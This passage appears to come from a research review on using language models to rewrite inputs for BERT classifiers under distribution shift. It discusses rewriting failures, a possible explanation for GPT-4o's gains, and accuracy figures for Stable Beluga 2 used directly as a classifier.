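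Small rewriters do not always keep to their constraints. In one example from Song and colleagues, a tweet about a footballer with a tight calf became "The product arrived with a slight defect last Saturday", apparently because the examples in the prompt were Amazon reviews. Another rewrite turned the title of Nirvana's song "Stay Away" into advice to avoid the album. The researchers found such failures mostly in short texts with implied meanings, where style and content are hard to separate, but did not count them.

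Another possible explanation for the large gains with GPT-4o is that it does the difficult part of the classification itself. To preserve an opinion, GPT-4o must first recognise it, and it may then express it more plainly than the writer did, leaving BERT little to work out. Song and colleagues did not test GPT-4o as a classifier, so their results cannot confirm or rule this out.

O'Brien and colleagues also tested their weaker rewriter, Stable Beluga 2, directly as a classifier on the shifted data. It scored 50.6% on sentiment and 80.5% on news, well below BERT with in-context rewriting. On toxicity it scored 71.8%, better than BERT or T5 with either kind of rewriting. Current language models are far stronger, and answering with a label takes much less computation than writing four new versions of a text. Rewriting therefore makes most sense when the existing classifier must be kept, for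 example because it has learned an organisation's labelling rules from many thousands of examples.
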